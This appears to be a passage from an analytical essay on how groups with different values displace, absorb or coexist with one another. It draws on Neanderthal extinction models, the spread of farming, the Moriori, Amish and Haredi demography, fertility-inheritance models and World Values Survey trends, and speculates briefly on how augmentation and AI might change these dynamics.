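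*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) added spatial spread to the model. Modern humans can then arrive in two waves. The first has a low population density and few skilled people, and modern humans and Neanderthals coexist behind it. A second wave, driven by the cultural difference between them, may later replace the Neanderthals. Someone observing the period between the waves could easily have concluded that coexistence would last.

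Feldman also worked on a model in which neither species has any advantage. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated a Europe in which one band at a time dies out at random and a copy of another randomly chosen band, of either species, takes its place. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may fill the gap instead. If modern humans die out in Europe, more arrive later, but Neanderthals cannot return once they die out, so modern humans always replace them eventually.

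Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. A newcomer band that gains a place has about one chance in 100 that its descendants will eventually hold the whole continent. If 100 such bands gain a place at different times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. With 500 bands, it is more than 99 per cent.

Replacement by chance must also happen fast enough to fit the archaeological dates. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject their model only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. The steady advance by modern humans that archaeologists see could also be due to chance, though it doesn't look random. Only the simulations that end in replacement are comparable with what happened, and many of those look steady in their final phase.

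In the model, neither species has better abilities, but migrants keep arriving from a large modern human population elsewhere. This makes modern humans safer, because a group with a secure homeland can survive many failures in new territory, any one of which would end a group without a homeland.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated Neanderthal populations of between 50 and 5,000 over 10,000 years, with no modern humans present. They based birth and death rates on modern populations. Inbreeding endangered only the population of 50. Allee effects, such as the difficulty of finding mates when people are few, did far more harm. In a population of 1,000, all ten simulations ended in extinction when Allee effects lengthened the average interval between births from three years to four.

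Birth intervals among present-day hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Since groups with four-year intervals have survived, the model's result must also depend on its death rates. The timing is also hard to explain, because Neanderthal numbers had been low for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can last a long time before dying out by chance. They add that modern humans may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them.

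New DNA evidence weakens the case that inbreeding caused Neanderthals' extinction. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) obtained genetic data from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France (*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*). They found no build-up of harmful mutations over time and no sign of the mating between close relatives seen in earlier Neanderthals from Siberia. Cosimo Posth, who also worked on that study, led another that found low genetic diversity among late Neanderthals and suggested that all those in Europe came from a single surviving lineage. He told Live Science that this might have contributed to their extinction (*'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*). The two findings are compatible, since a population can have little diversity without deteriorating further, and neither rules out that Neanderthals died out because their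 numbers were small.

Neanderthals could also have disappeared by absorption. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) modelled small groups of modern humans who repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities and had children there. In their model, modern human genes replaced nearly all the Neanderthal ones within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Suppose newcomers made up 1 per cent of the parents in each 25-year generation. After 10,000 years, only 1.8 per cent of the original ancestry would remain, without anyone dying early.

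Absorption resembles conversion, because the group disappears while its people leave descendants. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no evidence of recent interbreeding with modern humans among the late Neanderthals they studied, although the two species overlapped in the region. Absorption is therefore a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance there.

In November 2026, a further simulation gave more weight to competition. Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo (2026), in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, combined estimates of the food supply with simulated bands of Neanderthals and modern humans. Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of simulations in which modern humans remained few, even when the environment changed severely, according to Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de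 los neandertales* (2026). When modern humans multiplied and spread, Neanderthal extinction became much more likely, even without better technology or fighting. Neanderthal bands that stayed in contact with others lasted longer.

EFE's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026) reports that modern humans could reach population densities about 25 per cent higher than Neanderthals could. If this reflects their carrying capacities, the competition equations imply that Neanderthals would die out only if the two species' niche overlap was at least 0.8. Two species that hunted the same animals might well have overlapped that much, so a modest advantage in density could have been enough to displace Neanderthals.

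These simulations imply that Neanderthals would probably have survived if modern humans had stayed away, while Vaesen and colleagues' models suggest that they might have died out anyway. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 specialists to rate possible causes of the extinction from 0 to 6. Small population size scored highest, at 4.4. Demographic causes as a whole averaged 3.4, environmental causes 3.1 and competition 2.4, and the specialists disagreed widely about the last two.

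The same uncertainty could arise if the abstainers disappeared. Their disappearance alone would not show whether the augmenters had outcompeted them, absorbed them or merely isolated their villages from one another. The remedy for competition would have been protected land, for absorption retaining more members, and for isolation better links between villages.

### Farmers and foragers in Europe

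Farming spread from the Aegean to Britain between about 6500 and 4000 BCE, at roughly 1 kilometre a year. In 1971, the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Cavalli-Sforza explained this speed with an equation that Fisher had used for the spread of genes:

v = 2√(rD)

Here r is the farmers' growth rate where land is plentiful, and D is half the average squared distance they move per year along the line of advance. If children typically settle 25 kilometres from their parents and a generation lasts 25 years, D is 12.5 square kilometres a year. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the farming frontier advances by 1 kilometre a year, even if no one plans a conquest or heads in a particular direction.

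People who already live on the land slow the advance. In Wakano and colleagues' version, the minimum speed becomes

v = 2√(rD(1 − αK₁/K₂))

where K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities of the residents and the newcomers, and α measures how strongly each resident competes with the newcomers. If α is 1 and farmland supports 20 times as many farmers as foragers, the foragers slow the farmers by only 2.5 per cent. Residents who were as numerous as the newcomers, with α at 0.6, would slow them by 37 per cent. A sparse population is thus almost no obstacle to a dense one, even if it uses exactly the same land.

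Ancient DNA shows whether farmers moved or foragers copied them, which the speed of farming's spread alone does not reveal. Wolfgang Haak and colleagues reported in 2015 that the first farmers in Germany, Hungary and Spain were closely related to one another and distinct from the local foragers. The farmers' ancestors came mainly from Anatolia and the Aegean, and local foragers often contributed less than a tenth of their ancestry. So the descendants of earlier farmers brought farming to most of Europe, and only a minority of foragers took it up at first.

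Between 6,000 and 5,000 years ago, forager ancestry rose again among farmers in much of Europe, often to a fifth or more. Some foragers had evidently survived near the farmers for many centuries, and their descendants married into farming communities. Those descendants grew crops and kept animals, so the foragers' way of life did not return with their ancestry. The farmers' share of ancestry later fell too. By about 4,500 years ago, people in Germany associated with the Corded Ware culture traced around three quarters of their ancestry to herders from the steppe.

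Assadi thinks few people would have chosen the change to farming, but he rejects Jared Diamond's description of it as "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", because a mistake requires a choice and Stone Age people had no way to coordinate one across a continent. The DNA evidence supports him on this point but changes the story for Europe. Farming spread there largely because farming families had more surviving children, some of whom cleared land a little further on, rather than because foragers reluctantly took up farming under pressure. Each farming family may have been content with its decision.

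Height is one test of his claim that early farmers were less healthy. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. Allowing for genes matters because the farmers and foragers came from different populations. Relative to their genetic potential, the early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than the people who lived before them.

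Signs of disease in skeletons can mislead. More damaged skeletons can mean that more people survived disease, because an infection that kills a child quickly may leave no mark on the bones, while a long illness that the child survives does. The height comparison is less open to this objection, though its margin of error is wide. If early farmers were less healthy, farming is a case in which competition favoured a way of life that supported more people over one that gave each person a better life.

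### How often groups disappeared in New Guinea

When war selects among norms, as in Turchin's simulation, the speed of selection depends on how often groups disappear. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected evidence on how often this happens from anthropologists' accounts of small farming societies in New Guinea. Many of these accounts were recorded soon after first contact with Europeans.

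According to Kolodny and Feldman's summary, between about 2 and 30 per cent of groups disappeared in each generation. Groups usually ended when enemies drove them off their land. Some members were killed, but many survived and scattered to live with relatives and allies elsewhere, and their children grew up among their hosts and adopted their ways.

Soltis and his co-authors estimated that a single norm that helped groups survive would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose only groups without the norm disappear, and the remaining groups take their places in proportion to their numbers. If 20 per cent of the groups without the norm disappear in each 25-year generation, it spreads from 10 to 90 per cent of groups in about 490 years. At 10 per cent it takes about 1,040 years, and at 2 per cent about 5,400.

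These are favourable assumptions, because many groups disappear for reasons unrelated to any one norm. Refugees may also bring their old norms, which reduces the differences between groups. Soltis and his co-authors concluded that this process was too slow to explain cultural changes that take decades or a few centuries. People can adopt a successful neighbour's customs much faster than war can remove everyone who lacks them.

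The estimate is somewhat reassuring for groups whose norms are a slight disadvantage in war, because selection against them could take many centuries. But a particular group with a stronger enemy nearby could lose its land in a single war, long before anyone could detect a trend across the region. The New Guinea rates also come from groups with similar technology. A group with much better weapons could displace its neighbours far more quickly, as happened on the Chatham Islands.

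### The Moriori and the law against killing

The Moriori are descended from Polynesians who settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, around 500 years ago. According to their traditions, a leader called Nunuku-whenua banned killing after a period of fighting between groups. Men could still settle quarrels with staffs, but they had to stop when anyone drew blood. The Moriori kept this law for many generations, and it probably helped them survive on small islands with little food and no neighbours.

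In late 1835, a European ship brought about 900 members of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from New Zealand in two voyages. They carried guns and had experience of New Zealand's wars, which guns had made far deadlier. The Moriori, who numbered around 1,660 after European diseases had reduced their population, fed and cared for the arrivals, many of whom were weak from the voyage.

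When the Māori began to claim the land, Moriori men met at Te Awapātiki to decide what to do. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a moral obligation, and that they could not give it up just because keeping it had become dangerous. The council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources, but the invaders attacked before it could make the offer. They killed some 200 to 300 people and enslaved the rest.

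Disease, overwork and despair killed many more. The invaders also forbade Moriori to marry one another, which stopped most births. In 1862, Moriori elders counted 101 survivors, a loss of about 94 per cent in less than 30 years. A British magistrate ended their enslavement in 1863, but in 1870 a land court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, largely on the basis that they had conquered the islands.

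A value shaped this outcome more directly than in any of the other cases. The Moriori considered fighting and had enough people to attempt it, but declined because of what they believed. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, individuals who help everyone similarly lose ground to those who help only their own kind. The law does not fully explain the outcome, because the invaders had guns and experience of war, and the Moriori might have lost even if they had fought. Their best chance would have been to resist at the start, when the newcomers were weak and divided between two voyages.

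The law had also worked well while everyone on the islands accepted it. Then a group arrived that did not, and Moriori had no outside power to call on in time. Britain's later intervention shows that an external authority can save a people without restoring its position, since it freed the survivors but confirmed the loss of their land.

The Moriori survived, although New Zealand schoolbooks long taught that they had died out. Many people also believed that the Moriori ended with the death in 1933 of Tommy Solomon, the last person known to have only Moriori ancestry. But his descendants and other families kept their identity, and about 1,000 people described themselves as Moriori in New Zealand's 2018 census. In 2020, the government signed a settlement that included an apology, land and NZ$18 million. Measured by population or land, the conquest displaced the Moriori almost completely, but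 they still honour Nunuku's law, the value that left them exposed to it.

### Unequal coexistence in Central Africa

Farmers do not always replace foragers. Farming peoples began to spread through the rainforests of Central Africa several thousand years ago, but forager peoples such as the Aka, Baka, Mbuti and Efe still live there. One 2016 estimate put their total number at about 900,000, although many now also farm or work for wages.

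For much of this time, foragers and farmers have traded. Foragers supply meat, honey and other forest products, and work in the farmers' fields, in return for crops, iron tools and cloth. Families on both sides often keep these relationships over generations. Farmers also turn to foragers as healers, musicians and experts on the forest.

Two conditions discussed in the models seem to have helped foragers and farmers coexist. The two groups use different parts of the forest, so their niches overlap less than those of European farmers and foragers, who wanted the same fertile valleys, and each group has needed something from the other. Dense forest and disease also made it hard for farmers to clear and occupy the whole region.

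Farmers commonly treat foragers as social inferiors, and some speak of particular forager families as their own. Forager women sometimes marry farmers, but farmer women rarely marry foragers, so the farming population gains more from intermarriage. Many forager peoples speak languages that came from farmers, so they have given up part of their culture while keeping a distinct identity and way of life. Whether this counts as coexistence depends on how much independence a group needs to live by its values.

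Foragers now face harsher conditions. Logging, mining and new farms are shrinking the forest, and governments have created nature reserves on land where foragers lived. In the early 1990s, for example, Uganda evicted Batwa people from forests it had made into national parks to protect gorillas. The farmers who had traded with the foragers did not need all of the foragers' land, but more powerful outsiders wanted it.

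This is a more realistic model of coexistence for the abstainers than a treaty between equals. They might keep their valley because the augmenters valued their food or skills and had little other use for the land. Their safety would then end when either condition changed, even if they stayed on good terms with their nearest neighbours. They might also survive for centuries with low status and little say over the laws.

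### What these cases leave out

Five cases are too few to estimate how often coexistence lasts, and they are not a random sample. Archaeologists notice when one way of life replaces another, but two groups that live peacefully side by side may leave little trace of a boundary. Groups that vanished without leaving any identified bones or tools are also missing. It is hard to say whether these gaps make displacement look more or less common than it was.

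Winners or outsiders wrote most of the records of displacement. The Moriori elders' list of their dead is unusual because it comes from the people who lost. The last foragers of Europe left no such document, and anthropologists reached New Guinea after some groups had already disappeared. Statements about what the displaced groups wanted are therefore much less certain than statements about when they lost their land.

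The most important difference between past groups and future ones is that no past group could design its successors. European farmers' children married people of forager descent, New Guinea refugees raised their children among their hosts, and modern humans outside Africa still carry Neanderthal DNA. Even when one group completely displaced another, some of the displaced group's descendants, and occasionally its customs, entered the group that replaced it. Augmenters could end this mixing if they fixed their children's values in advance or lived as uploads that could not have children with anyone else.

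## Present-day demography: fast-growing minorities

In the opening case, abstainer couples raise two children each and lose ground to augmenters who raise three. The communities today that most resemble the abstainers have many more children than that. The Amish are Anabaptist Christians in North America who use horses and buggies instead of owning cars. The Haredim are ultra-Orthodox Jews who follow their rabbis' rulings in daily life, mostly live apart from other people and regard religious study as the highest calling for men. The Amish and Israel's Haredim each double about every 20 years, largely because of what they believe about family and community. Their growth is the best-measured case of selection among values today.

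As in the models of conversion, a group's growth per generation is roughly

growth factor = (births per woman / 2) × retention

With six births per woman and 85 per cent retention, the factor is 2.55. The formula leaves out early deaths and people who join from outside. At this rate, 10,000 abstainers would become 116 million after ten generations, compared with 577,000 augmenters. The valley would run out of room long before then, but a community that refuses most technology can outgrow one that accepts it.

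### The Amish and the Haredim in figures

About 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. The college gives a population doubling time of about 20 years, and *How Do I Count Thee?* found similar times for most other measures of Amish society, such as households and congregations. Growth may be slowing. The increase since 2017 implies a doubling time of 22 years, and the increase in the latest year implies 28. But the number of congregations rose by 5.5 per cent in that year, so the latest population estimate may be too low.

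Two Israeli institutes disagree about the number of Haredim. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put it at 1.45 million, or 14.3 per cent of Israel's population. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, put it at 1.31 million, or 12.9 per cent. Regev and Miletzky's institute, which works on Haredi policy, objects to portrayals of the community as a threat to the country, so it has some interest in a low figure. However, they identify Haredim from detailed administrative records.

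| | Amish | Haredim, higher estimate | Haredim, lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 421,200 | 1.45 million | 1.31 million |
| Births per woman | 5 or more | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Retention | 85% or more | 87% | 86.5% |
| Growth factor per generation | at least 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Growth per year | 3.2% | 4.2% | 3.45% |
| Doubling time | 22 years | 17 years | 20 years |

The forecasts differ even more. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics expects 6.4 million Haredim in 2065, or 32 per cent of the population. Regev and Miletzky expect between 3.8 million (18 per cent), if Haredi fertility averages five births per woman, and 5.1 million (23 per cent), if it stays at 6.2. About half of the gap between 32 and 23 per cent comes from the number of Haredim. The other half comes from the rest of the population, which Regev and Miletzky assume will keep growing at today's rates and reach about 17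 million, rather than the Bureau's 13.5 million.

People leaving Haredi communities also slow their growth. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* lowers the official forecast of the Haredi population in 2067 by 14 per cent, to 5.86 million. The Taub Center had estimated in 2020 that, if people kept leaving at the current rate, there would be about 35 Haredim for every 100 other Jews by 2059, instead of 50.

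Haredim are a diverse group. The next table combines the institute's 2017 figures on leaving with Regev and Miletzky's figures for the three largest streams.

| Stream | People | Births per woman | Share who left | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic | 384,000 | 7.0 | 5.4% | 3.3 |
| Lithuanian | 450,000 | 6.6 | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Sephardi | 424,000 | 5.3 | 26.4% | 2.0 |

After two generations at these rates, Sephardim would fall from 34 to 16 per cent of the three streams combined. The real decline would probably be smaller, because Sephardim also make up most of the people who join, and many who leave are the children of joiners.

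The share of Israelis raised in Haredi homes who leave the community has been rising. Of those born between 1997 and 2001, 12.5 per cent no longer call themselves Haredi, compared with about 7.5 per cent of most groups born between the 1960s and 1981. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* takes these figures from Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave. But about 13 per cent of those born between 1957 and 1961 also left. Retention improved when Haredi society closed itself off in the 1970s, so a community can influence how many of its children stay.

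These losses are far too small to stop Haredi growth. Haredi women have 6.2 births on average, and other Israeli Jewish women have 2.3. Haredi retention would have to fall to about 37 per cent before Haredim grew only as fast as a group that had 2.3 births per woman and kept all its children. Religious and traditional Jews, who fall between the Haredi and secular extremes, keep fewer of their children. According to the Pew Research Center, only about six in ten Israeli Jews raised religious or traditional have stayed so, compared with 93 per cent of those raised secular.

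### The case that large families will win

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann made the best-known version of this case in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). Moderate churches lose many of their children to secular life, while strict groups have large families and keep themselves apart from the wider society. Secular populations with fewer than two children per couple need converts or immigrants to maintain their numbers. Kaufmann expected secularisation in western Europe to level off around the middle of this century. His forecast extrapolates from current differences in births and retention, so it holds only if they last.

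*Religion, fertility and genes* (Rowthorn, 2011) presents a genetic model in which religious groups can lose many members. In the model, culture alone determines how many children people have, and religious people have more. A gene makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious. Carriers who leave a religious group carry the gene into the rest of the population, and some of their descendants may become religious again. Defection keeps the religious group smaller than it would otherwise be, but the gene still spreads through the whole population.

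Collins gives some of the results in *Heritability of religion and fertility*. If religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. If they have only 1.3 times as many, the gene may need several hundred generations to become dominant from a low base. Even if half of the religious group's children defect, the gene can reach most of the population within 20 generations. Rowthorn speculates that secular people would then be more inclined to conservatism and obedience to authority. A religious group could therefore change the wider population even through the members who leave it.

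Religion would have to keep producing large families for all twenty generations, or about 500 years. Two thirds of former Haredim still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, which fits Rowthorn's model, but a religious upbringing could explain this without a genetic predisposition.

Jason Collins concluded more generally that any heritable disposition that raises fertility, such as a dislike of contraception or a wish for a large family, will spread. In 2019 he and Lionel Page built this into a forecast of world population. The United Nations assumes that fertility in countries with small families will settle around a long-term level. Collins and Page instead let it rise, because people from large families form a growing part of each generation and partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more children.

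Suppose women have 1.7 children on average, with a variance of 1.7. The average child then grows up in a family of 2.7 children, because large families contain a disproportionate share of children. If children inherit a fifth of the difference between their family's size and the population average, fertility rises to 1.9 in the next generation and to about 2.1 in the third, which is roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. The fourth generation would exceed that level. Collins and Page concluded that world population was unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future.

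It is uncertain how strongly family size is inherited. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early research on the British upper classes, in which correlations between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s, although most research elsewhere has found it stable or rising. A theorem of Fisher's, explained in *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population*, also gives a reason to expect a weak link, because it implies that variation lasts only in traits weakly related to reproductive success. However, contraception may have given some of these traits an importance they did not have before.

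### Why high fertility may not last

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, distinguish the family size people are inclined to want from the way of life they adopt. In their model, children inherit inclinations from their parents but may copy a small-family way of life from others. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains that if children inherit these inclinations faithfully, large families eventually dominate, even if 80 per cent of people start with a preference for small ones. Low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that appeal to those from large families. For example, a demanding career might attract one generation, and something not yet invented the next.

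Incomplete inheritance can have a similar effect. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, divide people into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. If nobody switches from low to high, the high type shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

where F is the number of daughters per woman and p is the fraction of them who remain the high type. This is the growth factor used above, since daughters are about half of all births. Even the Amish factor of 2.1 is well clear of the limit.

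Arenberg and colleagues also give an example with switching in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom remain high-fertility, and low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. Mothers' and daughters' fertility are then strongly correlated, but the population settles at about three quarters high-fertility people and shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation. The example refutes the claim that inheritance guarantees population growth, but not the claim that large families will displace small ones, since a group can become the majority while the total population shrinks.

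The stronger evidence against lasting dominance is that fertility in fast-growing groups tends to fall. Arenberg and colleagues found that in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by the age of 30 than women born in the early 1950s. In India, the number fell in all 16 groups they examined, defined by region, religion, education and whether people lived in towns. In the United States, completed fertility was about 20 per cent lower among women born in the 1970s than among those born in the 1940s, for both religious and non-religious women. Religious families therefore kept the same relative advantage, but the share of Americans who said they were religious still fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

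Several groups with high birth rates have lost most of that advantage quickly. Bostrom cites the Hutterites' average of nine children, but by the end of the twentieth century they had roughly half as many, as they married later and some began to use birth control. Women in Quebec, then known for large Catholic families, averaged about four children in the late 1950s and about 1.4 by the mid-1980s. Israeli Arabs had more children than Haredim for most of the 1970s, with a peak of 6.2 births per woman, but now average 2.6. Someone who extended the trends of 1975 would have wrongly expected Israeli Arabs to grow faster than Haredim.

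Regev and Miletzky estimate that Haredi fertility also changed direction, rising from 4.8 births per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then falling to 6.2 by 2020. Haredi women had about 3.7 times as many children as other Jewish women at the peak and have about 2.7 times as many now. In the Haredi town of Elad, fertility fell from 8.5 to 5.2 in two decades, and Haredi women in Tel Aviv average 3.4. Contact with other ways of life may reduce family size, though Haredim who want smaller families may also be more likely to move to Tel Aviv.

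### Hanson on cultural drift

Insular, fast-growing groups are central to Hanson's more recent argument about what he calls cultural drift. People can try a new tool or business on their own, but they cannot easily depart from their society's norms about marriage, schooling or status. He thinks these norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones shrink or copy their rivals. This requires many different cultures, strong selection among them, surroundings that do not change too fast, and little random change within each one.

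He thinks all four conditions have worsened over the past few centuries. Thousands of peasant cultures merged into nations, and the nations' elites now share something close to a single world culture. Wealth, peace and medicine keep badly adapted cultures alive. Surroundings change faster, and activists deliberately rewrite norms. Firms and technologies still improve because many of them compete, but the values everyone shares can drift in harmful directions with nothing to correct them.

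Hanson sees low fertility as the clearest symptom. He expects world population to peak and decline, and innovation to slow with it. Groups like the Amish and the Haredim would then replace today's dominant culture over the next few centuries, much as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire. This is arithmetically possible. If the Amish kept growing at their rate since 2017, they would match today's non-Amish US population of about 340 million in about 215 years.

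One objection is that random drift should take different societies in different directions, whereas fertility has fallen almost everywhere that schooling, city life and contraception have spread. This looks more like a common response to new conditions. If so, the same conditions could make Amish and Haredi families smaller too. Regev and Miletzky suggest that housing costs and women's more demanding jobs have already begun to do this among Haredim.

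Another objection is that much of what Hanson counts as drift may be moral progress. Activists also ended slavery and won legal equality for women, and a norm that leads to fewer descendants can still be good for the people who live by it. Hanson can reply that good norms will not last if the people who hold them dwindle. That is a reason to worry about their future, but it does not make the norms mistaken.

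His diagnosis is also hard to reconcile with his forecast, because a culture that keeps drifting would supply the stream of new small-family ways of life that Kolk and colleagues' model requires for low fertility to persist. The forecast therefore depends on whether insular groups can stay insular as they grow from hundreds of thousands of people to many millions. The Haredim are becoming less isolated in at least one respect, since 69 per cent of them now use the internet, up from 28 per cent in 2008. The Amish may find it easier to stay insular because they grow by founding small settlements. They started 43 in the past year, and more than half of all their settlements consist of a single congregation of 20 to 40 households.

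### What augmentation would change

Longer lives alone would give groups with low fertility only limited growth. If nobody died but couples had only 1.4 children, each generation would be 70 per cent as large as the one before, and the population would level off at about 3.3 times its original size. The Amish, at their recent growth rate, would grow that much in 38 years. A long-lived population could grow indefinitely only if its members continued to have children. One more child per couple every 50 years would add about 1 per cent a year, a third of the Amish rate.

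Artificial wombs would remove the burden of pregnancy but not the work of bringing up children, so they might change little where people have few children for lack of time, money or a partner. They would matter much more if AI could also do most of the childcare. A government or movement could then raise children without waiting for parents to want them, although nobody knows how many of those children would keep its values. Fast-growing groups could also adopt the parts of the technology that suit them. Haredi couples, for example, already use IVF with their rabbis' approval.

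Mind copying would overturn these comparisons. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber today's Amish in 19 months. Each copy would start with its original's values, so retention would be almost complete at first. Selection would then favour groups willing to copy themselves, which probably would not include the Amish.

### Numbers and influence

A growing minority gains votes more easily than wealth. The two main Haredi parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, won 8.2 per cent of the vote in 1992 and 14.1 per cent in 2022, according to Cahaner and Malach. But Haredim have a net income of about 4,000 shekels per person a month, compared with 8,300 among other Jews. If everyone else in Israel earned as much as non-Haredi Jews, Haredim would now receive about 7.5 per cent of total income. If they reached 32 per cent of the population in 2065 and the ratio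 between the two groups' incomes per person stayed the same, they would receive 19 per cent. If AI made everyone else's income per person grow two percentage points a year faster than theirs, they would receive only 9 per cent, despite having more than doubled their share of the population.

Unequal ownership of capital could widen the gap. Among Haredim, 11 per cent have savings in the capital market, compared with 28 per cent of other Jews. In the world that Trammell and Patel describe, where almost all income comes from capital, large families would divide a small inheritance among many heirs. The abstainers could then make up most of the population while owning little of the wealth. Their votes would still protect them as long as the government depended on voters and could tax the owners of the machines.

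Haredi growth also depends partly on people outside the group. Only 54 per cent of Haredi men have jobs, and many of the others study full time with state support. In 2003 a government without Haredi parties made deep cuts to child allowances, and Haredi fertility began its long decline soon afterwards. Regev and Miletzky think the cuts and the decline may be connected, although they also mention other social and economic changes.

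This dependence makes growth harder to sustain as the group gets larger, a form of frequency dependence. A country can support a small minority of full-time scholars more easily than a large one. Haredim already make up 23.5 per cent of Israelis eligible for military service, and most do not serve. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports that this share could reach 40 per cent by 2050, and that the economy could be 10 per cent smaller if Haredim don't integrate. AI labour and robot soldiers might remove the need for Haredim to work or fight, which would make them cheaper for the rest of the country to support but also less needed.

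A group can gain influence while it shrinks. Britain had perhaps 60,000 Quakers in the late seventeenth century and fewer than 20,000 by the middle of the nineteenth, partly because they expelled members who married outsiders. In that period Quakers founded major banks and made up nine of the 12 founders of the committee that began the national campaign against the slave trade in 1787.

The Amish are few and have little wealth by national standards, but they have won important exemptions from the law. In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school after the eighth grade, which makes it easier for the community to keep them as members. A rich country can exempt 0.1 per cent of its people in this way with almost no burden on the rest. At their recent growth rate, the Amish would number ten million in about a century, and the same exemption would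 then affect far more of the country's schools, workers and taxpayers.

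## Surveys of how far values differ and who would accept augmentation

The Amish needed an exemption from Wisconsin's school law because they want different things for their children than most Americans do. If such differences were fading, a group would lose less when another outgrew it, because the two groups would come to want much the same things.

### Whether values are converging

In the late twentieth century, many social scientists expected trade, industry and mass media to make the world's values more alike, mostly by making them more Western. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries questions such as whether divorce can be justified and whether children should learn obedience. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested the prediction with seven waves of the survey, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries. They converted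 the answers to 40 questions to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely the averages were spread. A growing spread means countries are becoming less alike.

Between 1981 and 2022, the spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and by 28 per cent across all 40 (Talhelm 2026, *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*). It grew most for questions about tolerance of individual choices, rising by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children.

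The table compares Australia with Pakistan, from each country's first survey to its latest, and Canada with Hong Kong, from about 2000 to about 2020. Percentages are the share of people who named a quality as important in children. The other figures are average answers on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Countries | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience in children | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 to 31 points |
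| Divorce is justifiable | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Responsibility in children | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34 to 5 points |

Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes throughout, about $25,000 per person in 2000 and $50,000 in 2020, but becoming richer did not give them the same values. In the last row, they moved in opposite directions but ended up closer together.

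Income per person was the only factor that clearly predicted how far a country's values lay from the global middle. Inequality, political rights and openness to the world did not. The link held in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Rich Western countries became much more tolerant, while many others grew richer without changing as much. Countries close to one another became more alike over the same period, roughly as in Axelrod's simulation of villages, where neighbours copy one another and the borders between regions remain. Within Europe, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that values diverged between 1990 and 2014 along the geopolitical division that appeared after communism collapsed.

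Other researchers have found a worldwide trend towards individualism. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values of independence between 1960 and 2011. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compared 18 countries in the late 1990s and the early 2010s and also found a shift towards the values of rich Western countries, though it varied by trait. These results are compatible with divergence, because countries can all move in the same direction while the gaps between them widen if the ones in front move faster, as Canada did on homosexuality.

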